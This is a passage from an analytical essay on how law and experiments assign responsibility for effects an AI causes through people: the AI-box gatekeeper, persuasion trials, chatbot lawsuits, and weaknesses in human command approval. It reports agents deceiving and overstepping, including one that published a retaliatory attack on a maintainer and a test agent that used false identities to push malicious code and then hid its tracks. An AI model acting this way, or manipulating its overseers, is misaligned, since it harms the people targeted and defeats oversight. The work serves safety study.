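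A different panel of the Court of Appeal (2026) quashed the conviction in April. It reasoned that Field's secret intention didn't change what Farquhar was doing when he drank the whisky, so it didn't make Farquhar's decision uninformed. The prosecution appealed, and the questions listed in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) included whether the court should reconsider Kennedy. On 2 December, five justices agreed that the trial judge's directions were wrong. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* quotes Lord Leggatt explaining that the effects of alcohol don't depend on what the person pouring it intends. Field now faces a retrial, so the ruling doesn't decide whether he murdered Farquhar.

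A released AI is more like the false friend than the whisky, because what it does outside depends on its goals. Suppose it tells the gatekeeper only true things but doesn't mention that it plans to take over a power grid. She then misjudges the danger of releasing it, as the swimmer misjudges the danger of the sea. If the swimmer's choice is uninformed, so is hers, and the release still counts as the AI's act.

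The manipulated release is hard to classify because the gatekeeper knows that she is opening the box, and the AI's invented story concerns her reasons for doing so. If the story is that a child will die unless she acts, it misinforms her about what the release will achieve, which seems enough to make her choice uninformed. If the story only makes her feel sorry for the AI, she may know everything relevant about what she is doing. The ruling in Field concerned a hidden intention and doesn't settle the effect of other lies.

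### Are human choices special causes?

One objection to the autonomy doctrine is that choices have causes too. Researchers can predict what people will do, and advertising can cause sales to rise even though every customer is free not to buy. Williams accepted that scientists can study human behaviour as the result of causes, but he regarded the doctrine as a rule for deciding who is responsible, not as a scientific theory.

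The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought it was a poor rule even for that purpose. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. His own rule was that the more predictable the second person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain. He also considered how strong an influence that person needed before acting. If a trivial remark was enough, her own character explains most of the act, but if it took an influence that would have moved almost anyone, the act belongs partly to whoever exerted it.

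This seems to excuse someone who finds a person with a weakness and needs to push them only slightly. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, which builds on Feinberg, avoids this result by holding people responsible when they knowingly exploit such a weakness. An AI that has learned which sentence will sway a particular gatekeeper would therefore still be responsible, even though it needed only one sentence.

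Critics also say that courts don't apply Hart and Honoré's conditions consistently. The man in Kennedy used heroin, and philosophers often use an addict reaching for a drug as the standard example of unfree action. In another case, police returned fire at a gunman who was using a hostage as a shield, and killed the hostage. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that no plausible reading makes the officer's shot unfree or uninformed, but the gunman remained responsible for the death.

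The best defence of the rule is that assigning responsibility involves more than predicting what will happen. If a chemistry teacher were responsible for everything her adult students foreseeably did with what she taught them, teaching would be risky. Treating the students' choices as their own protects people who share information and respects the students' ability to decide for themselves.

Canada's highest court recently made explicit the distinction between causation and responsibility in Hemmings v Padmore, a case about a woman who suffered brain damage after complications during a caesarean. *Hemmings v. Padmore, 2026 SCC 34* (Canadian Litigation Counsel, 2026) explains that a court must first decide whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's negligence. The court then decides whether the injury was too remote, which depends on whether it was reasonably foreseeable.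 *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously dropped the term "legal causation" for the second step, because only the first is a strictly causal question.

If the rule about voluntary acts also belongs to the second step, the objection that choices have causes is much weaker. But the rule can then only help people decide which of an AI's effects on the world to blame the AI for, not measure how large those effects are.

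### How people assign blame

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people make similar judgments. In *Manipulating Morality* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw ran five studies in which participants read short stories about someone who does wrong in a difficult situation that another person created. In some versions the other person set up the situation to bring about the wrong, while in others he didn't intend it.

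Participants blamed a person less for doing wrong when another person had intended the act. This happened only when the act closely matched the other person's intention, so a plan that led to a different wrong didn't reduce the blame. A further study traced the effect to participants' belief that the other person was controlling the one who acted. The last two studies found that the effect didn't come from participants dividing a fixed amount of blame between two people or from their thinking that the situation left less choice.

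Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo reported seven experiments in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017). The first confirmed that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, and the others tested which features of the manipulation mattered. People judged the person least responsible when the manipulation bypassed her mental states, so that the outcome no longer depended on what she believed or wanted.

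Murray and Lombrozo's explanation is that someone determined to bring about an outcome will try another method if the first one fails, so the outcome depends less on how the intermediary responds. A boxed AI with many arguments ready would be in a similar position, since a gatekeeper who rejected the first would then hear the second.

These results partly conflict with the ruling in Field. Lord Leggatt reasoned that an intention has no physical effect until someone acts on it, whereas the participants treated an intention as relevant to who was in control. Both could be right, because whether Farquhar knew what he was drinking and whether Field controlled him are different questions. The participants judged short stories about human manipulators, so they may judge an AI differently.

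### The chatbot lawsuits

Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over deaths in which the user carried out the final act. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ended a negligent person's liability, with some exceptions. In Tate v Canonica (1960), a California appeal court held that someone whose negligence caused a mental illness could be liable if the illness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress could be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

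In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after months of using Character Technologies' app for talking to fictional characters. She alleged that the app's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship and that the app's design was dangerous for children.

In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those for negligence and a defective product. The companies had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words, but she declined to accept this at that stage. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app caused the death. In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. A settlement leaves the question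 about Setzer's own act unanswered, because it isn't an admission or a finding.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over his death. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about methods of suicide. They later amended their claim to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards, which moved the case from carelessness towards intentional misconduct. Under a rule like the one in Tate, that difference can decide whether a person's own act ends someone else's liability.

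OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. This is close to an argument about an intervening act, since it traces the harm to the user's actions rather than to the company's product. The parents' allegations and OpenAI's answer are each one side's account.

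Both boys were minors, and both families say the boys were in serious distress. The principle in Kennedy covers informed adults of sound mind, so even a complete victory for either family would have little bearing on an adult gatekeeper who understands her decision.

A third lawsuit, from December 2025, concerns harm to someone who hadn't used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her adult son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. The alleged harm passed from the chatbot's output through its user to another person, as in the three-node graph. But if the son was as deluded as the estate alleges, he was not an informed intermediary either.

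### A gatekeeper who is correctly informed

The four scenarios come out as follows if courts' tests for people are applied to an AI:

| Scenario | Free and informed choice breaks the chain | Foreseeable choice does not break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Requested answer | The operator's act | In the AI's footprint |
| Argued release | The gatekeeper's act, if she knows the AI's aims | In the AI's footprint |
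| Manipulated release | In the AI's footprint, if the lie leaves her uninformed | In the AI's footprint |
| Silent AI | The operator's act | In the footprint only if the AI had a duty to speak |

Suppose the gatekeeper knows what the AI can do and what it wants, has checked its argument, and opens the box under no pressure. Under Hart and Honoré's test, only she counts as the cause of the release, even if the AI chose the argument because it predicted that she would accept it. Feinberg would attribute part of the release to the AI because it chose the argument on that prediction, and a larger part if hardly anyone could have resisted the argument.

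The gatekeeper's choice breaks the causal chain only between the AI and its release. Whatever the AI does afterwards with its own access to the outside world is a direct effect, because it no longer needs her decision. The AI's later acts may then stand between the gatekeeper and the harm. The same test could relieve her of responsibility for those acts if the AI can make free and informed choices, but if it is only a machine, they remain consequences of her opening the box.

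Her employer might be liable in either case. In *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (August 2026), the barrister David Hart compared escapes by AI systems to Rylands v Fletcher, a nineteenth-century case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine through old shafts. The mill owner was liable although he hadn't known that the shafts were connected to the mine. Later courts allowed a defence when a stranger causes the escape, but an employee the owner has put in charge of the reservoir doesn't count as a stranger. If judges extended this rule to AI, a company could not avoid liability by proving that its gatekeeper had understood the argument and freely opened the box.

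## Trials that measure how far AI systems move people

Courts that follow Hemmings v Padmore first decide whether an injury would have happened anyway. Experimenters can ask the same question about the effects of an AI's words by comparing what people do with and without them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses a working definition of influence that depends on this comparison. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) writes that an AI influences someone when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. This is close to the simple definition of the footprint, because "otherwise" implies a baseline. It is narrower in that the AI has to convince the person, so an operator who carries out a request without thinking about it might not count.

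### Averages and individuals

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the AI's message. Write Y₁ for what she does after talking to the AI and Y₀ for what she would have done otherwise. The effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀, but one of the two numbers is always missing. A randomised trial gets round this by assigning people by chance either to the AI or to some comparison activity. The two groups are then alike on average, so the comparison group shows roughly what the first group would have done without the AI:

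average effect = mean result with the AI − mean result in the comparison group

A trial like this estimates an AI's effect on a whole population, but it doesn't identify whose decisions the AI changed. Suppose 50 out of 100 people sign a petition after talking to an AI, and 30 out of 100 sign in the comparison group. The average effect is 20 percentage points. The AI may have persuaded 20 people and changed no one else's decision, or it may have persuaded 50 people who would have refused and put off all 30 who would have signed. The trial's results would be the same, although the AI changed 20 decisions in the first case and 80 in the second.

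Gausen prefers to test models with randomised trials because the effect of an argument also depends on who reads it, what they already thought and how long the conversation lasts. Scanning a model's replies for persuasive arguments would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't account for these factors.

### AI systems against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

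The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best performers in the skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with non-political chat | AI's lead over them |
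|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

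The two columns of figures use different baselines. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with non-political chat, but by fewer than 5 compared with an elite debater arguing for the same position. The second baseline resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's, in which another author is in the box, and it makes the AI's measured effect little more than a third as large.

The fourth experiment measured an action, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p compared with non-political chat. Talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p, although the canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

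*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on other actions, with 14,779 people. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. According to the later donation paper, this earlier work found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Researchers who measure only beliefs may therefore misjudge how much effect an AI has outside the box.

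The size of an AI's effect also depends on when someone measures it. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations, but the charity had already received the original ones. Likewise, a gatekeeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to open the box. A compulsory waiting period might help, though these trials don't show how much of the effect would fade in a day or a week.

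### Persuasion by number of claims

An earlier and much larger study suggests how the persuasion works. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction they tested, including appealing to the participant's moral values and telling stories. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

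Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the models that made the most claims were also less accurate on average. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the participant most, and they sent that one. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. The false claims may have been a by-product, since one model that was told to make up information made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

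The debater trials support the idea that volume matters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also made the replies shorter and slower, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference.

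Information and evidence seem to have produced most of the effect in these trials. If so, a definition that counts manipulation but leaves out information would miss most of the AI's influence. Designers who used Farquhar and colleagues' method to block emotional pressure but permit persuasion through evidence would leave the main route open.

Three explanations could account for the link between the number of claims and persuasion, and the data don't distinguish them:

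- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular reader.
- Readers take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

If a message persuades because each claim adds a little to the case, and the claims are true and relevant, El-Sayed and colleagues would call it rational persuasion. But judging a case by the number of arguments is a mental shortcut, and exploiting such a shortcut can count as manipulation under their definition. The same message could inform one reader and manipulate another, so its wording and the channel it came through aren't enough to tell which it did.

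Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. An operator therefore couldn't rely on her own impression to tell whether an AI had informed her, and would have to check its claims elsewhere. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, she would have about 23 seconds for each.

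### When a model has instructions to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tests more directly whether manipulative content makes a model more effective. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of the company's own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

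- One group read a set of information cards that favoured one side.
- Another talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer a risky investment fund. Its instructions told it not to deceive them.
- The last group talked to the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic with instructions to use them, and 8.8% did without. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative version did better on some measures of belief about investments and supplements. It was not significantly better at getting people to commit money on any of the three topics.

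Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. This doesn't show that they backfired, because the model may have used them more with people who were already resisting. Other tactics, such as maligning opponents, were associated with more change.

For public policy, the manipulative version's footprint would be more than three times as large as the other version's if it counted manipulative messages, but about the same if it counted changed beliefs. The baseline matters too. In the health studies, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing belief than people who read the cards, but they might still have been more likely to do so than people who read nothing.

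### Consultants who challenged the model

Most participants in these trials had no duty to check what they read. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of people who were trying to do that. Staff at the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 as the number of consultants in the study.)

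When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing".

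Some of these replies are what a good adviser would give. Someone who asks for a justification should expect figures and calculations, and an adviser who is right shouldn't back down just because a client objects. The model's behaviour was a problem when it defended a wrong answer. The study had no randomised comparison, so it can't show how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation because of the rhetoric. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

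But the study exposes a weakness in having an operator check an AI by questioning it. Each challenge gives the AI another chance to influence her, and her evidence comes from the source she is checking. The researchers recommend verifying facts outside the conversation and using a separate model to criticise the first one's answers.

### Approvers who almost never refuse

A person can also let an AI's output through without being persuaded of anything. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software, and many ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

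A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 97% of the commands were fine, a user who read every one closely would approve 97% of them. To judge how careful users are, we need to know whether their answers change when a command is dangerous.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

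The causal graph has the same shape as the one for the boxed AI:

agent's request → user's decision → command runs

A wire in the middle would pass on every request, whatever it contained. A perfect checker would pass on every safe request and no dangerous one. One way to place a real user between them is to subtract the approval rate for dangerous commands from the rate for ordinary ones. The testers' approval rate for ordinary commands isn't available, so suppose it was the same 97% as for real users:

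| Who decides | Ordinary commands approved | Dangerous commands approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wire | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Testers on average | 97% | 86.4% | 10.6 points |
| A perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

After 50 requests, the content of the command makes almost no difference to the user's decision. She is still a separate node in the graph, but if every command went through without her decision, the result would change for only about one dangerous command in twenty.

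Repeated attempts weaken the check further. If an agent made three dangerous requests, and the user had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each, she would refuse all three only about one time in 400. This probably exaggerates the danger, since someone who noticed one dangerous request would look harder at the next.

Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had a reason to emphasise the failures of human review. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and might have been more careful with their own code.

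The definitions from law and computer security disagree about such a user. The command was on her screen, so her approval meets van der Meyden's strictest condition, that she pass on only what she has observed. But if she clicked without reading, she hardly made the informed choice that Hart and Honoré require before responsibility passes to her. The AI Security Institute's definition is also hard to apply, because the command wouldn't have run without the request, but the agent didn't convince her of anything.

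The same users approve much less automatically when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. Some of them may prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger. But it suggests that how much a person's judgment matters depends partly on what she has to approve and how often.

### How far the results apply to a gatekeeper

An average shift of 13 points in agreement could lead to many releases or none, depending on where the gatekeepers started, so it can't be read as a 13% chance of opening the box. Suppose a gatekeeper would release an AI only if her agreement that this was safe rose above 90 out of 100. If she started at 80, a 13-point shift would take her to 93 and she would release it, but if she started at 5, the same shift would take her only to 18 and she would not.

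Most of the persuasion trials used short conversations with paid volunteers, who risked little by changing their minds. A trained gatekeeper would know she was dealing with an AI that might want to get out, and she could consult colleagues or decline to decide. Knowing the subject may also help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But a real gatekeeper might read an AI's messages for months, and the AI might be far more capable than the models in these trials.

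Two other studies come closer to a gatekeeper's situation in some respects. Gausen describes games with 16,000 people who had an incentive to keep information secret if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at extracting it. But these players had to work out whether they were talking to an AI, which a gatekeeper already knows. In the other trial, 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month, and the researchers varied how strongly the systems encouraged people to treat them as companions. Participants sought more of this companionship even as they enjoyed it less. The trial measured attachment, not willingness to comply with the AI, but its month-long span matches a gatekeeper's job better than a 14-minute conversation does.

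None of these trials tested a trained gatekeeper against a much more capable system with something serious at stake. Ethical rules make it hard to raise the stakes. The Google DeepMind researchers invented the investment funds and supplements in their studies because they thought causing participants real harm would be indefensible. An experimenter who wanted to test releases would have to use a box that was safe to open, and a gatekeeper who suspected this would have less reason to keep it closed, as in the role-play games.

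## Real people who acted on an AI's words or refused to

Outside the persuasion trials, people have had to decide how to respond to an AI when their jobs, their reputations or widely used software were at stake. These incidents have no comparison group, so readers have to rely on the accounts of the people involved to infer what would have happened without the AI.

### The engineer who found a chatbot a lawyer

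In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing an internal chatbot called LaMDA for hateful and discriminatory language. LaMDA could act only by producing text, much like an oracle. Over many conversations, it produced statements that it was a person and feared being turned off. Lemoine came to believe it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own.

In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document making this case. Google's ethicists and technologists reviewed it and told him that the evidence didn't support his claims. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. In June he published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and newspapers around the world covered the story. Google dismissed him in July.

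The sequence was:

LaMDA's text → Lemoine's belief → his decisions to find a lawyer and go public → worldwide publicity and the loss of his job

Google and Lemoine agree on most of these events but not on what they mean. Google said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. Lemoine told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and chose to hire the one he brought to his house. His account is therefore the main evidence for whether the idea came from LaMDA's text or from his own questions.

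Lemoine's questions affected LaMDA's answers. In the published transcript, he says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. LaMDA agrees. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person.

LaMDA stayed on Google's computers throughout, but under the simple definition the publicity is part of its footprint if there would have been none had LaMDA given Lemoine the answer it gave the reporter. Feinberg's rule would attribute most of the publicity to Lemoine, because Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Nobody has shown that LaMDA was aiming at release or publicity, and a text can have effects like these even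 if the AI has no incentive to cause them.

### A maintainer who rejected an agent's code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter the software, so he is a gatekeeper for any code an AI writes for it.

In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged the proposal clearly AI-generated and judged that the account ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to act on the internet with little supervision.

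Shambaugh rejected the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

The agent then looked up his past contributions and published a post that put his decision down to insecurity and prejudice. It linked to the post in a comment under the rejected proposal. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it called this a "counterattack" and complained that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but rejected its own 36% one. (The 36% is the agent's own measurement.)

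These posts are public, so what the agent wrote isn't in doubt. Shambaugh's claim that it was trying to shame him into accepting the code is an interpretation. The second post partly supports him, because its next steps include watching whether he responds and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers. But it also describes the attack as a permanent record of bad behaviour, and creating that record could have been the agent's whole aim.

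The code never went in. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone. But the rejection was itself one of the causes of what followed:

agent's code → Shambaugh's refusal → agent's post → effects on Shambaugh and on readers

If he had accepted the code, the agent would presumably not have written the post. So a proposal can change what happens even when the person refuses it.

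The agent published the post without any further human decision at that moment, so the post was a direct effect of its output and would count even under a definition that excludes effects that pass through people. The post's later effects did pass through people. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, which he hoped would limit the damage to his reputation. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. This is a rough estimate from one person's reading, and some of those commenters might have disliked his decision even without the post.

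The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had made them up, and withdrew the article. The false quotations depended on the agent's post, but also on a journalist's decision to use the tool without checking its output. Under the courts' foreseeability test, the hours Shambaugh spent on his reply would probably count, since people often defend themselves when attacked in public, but the invented quotations are harder to call foreseeable.

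The agent apologised after the attack, but the original post stayed online.

### What is known about the agent's own operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

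Shambaugh reproduces parts of the operator's statement. The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't restrict what the agent could publish. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

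The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. One clause of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials on either side suggest that a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the attack.

Nobody has independently confirmed this account. The agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night, which suggests that a program was doing the work, though a person could still have given it a short instruction. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) reprints his account with the word "allegedly"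 still in the incident title.

The agent's personality file might explain its behaviour without any such order. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit the file, so it is unclear who wrote each line.

If the operator ordered the attack, the agent was closer to a tool, and the post is part of both the operator's footprint and the agent's. If the statement is true, the operator had approved the agent's posts in advance without seeing them, which van der Meyden's strictest security condition forbids.

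### False identities in a government test

In July 2026, a different agent pressured a maintainer to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents live internet access. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so it could measure the most the models could do.

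AISI ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one test. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they can't be counted as 19 independent failures.

That agent proposed adding malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the maintainers, created false identities, and used these to urge one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

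AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but the agents' actions still had effects there:

- A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.
- AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users they had contacted.
- One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

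The maintainer couldn't have prevented the last of these by refusing the code, because those accounts and files reached the other agents without his approval.

AISI also responded to the incident by stopping all related tests, cutting off internal access to its most capable models and beginning to introduce tighter network controls and live monitoring. These changes would not have happened when they did without the agents' actions, so under the simple definition they are part of the footprint, even though they make a repeat less likely.

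AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. The agents were allowed to use the internet, and none tried to break into AISI's own systems. The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other computers, not from the public, so an agent could try to deceive a stranger without leaving it.

AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real but apparently treated the developers as part of the test. The maintainer received the same messages whatever the agent believed, and the agent's intention may not depend on that belief either. By Sahbane and colleagues' test, it intended to get the code approved if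 it would have dropped the false identities once approval was certain.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

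### What remains when the answer is no

The three incidents look very different depending on what counts as footprint:

| What counts | LaMDA | MJ Rathbun | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to pressure someone | None shown | Yes, on Shambaugh's reading | Yes |
| A changed belief | Lemoine's | Probably some readers' | None known in the maintainer |
| Someone's time or reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
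| The act the AI asked for | Yes, if it asked for a lawyer | No, the code stayed out | No, the code stayed out |

If only the human's final act counts, LaMDA is the only one of these systems that had an effect outside the box, even though nobody has shown that it was trying to achieve anything. Counting only attempts would instead include the two agents whose requests people refused and exclude LaMDA.

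Refused attempts matter because a different person might have accepted the same request. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If an agent sends malicious code to 14 maintainers, and each independently has a 95% chance of spotting it, there is about a 51% chance that at least one accepts it, a risk that someone who looked only at the first refusal would miss.

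Counting people's time has the opposite problem, because it includes every message that anyone reads. Shambaugh would also have spent time on a beginner's proposal, but he regarded teaching newcomers as the point of the task. Whether the same half-hour counts as a loss depends on what it was for, so the definition again depends on what people value.

A refusal also gives the AI new information. MJ Rathbun's post attacked the reason Shambaugh had given for rejecting its code, and the agent in AISI's test changed its story when someone challenged it.
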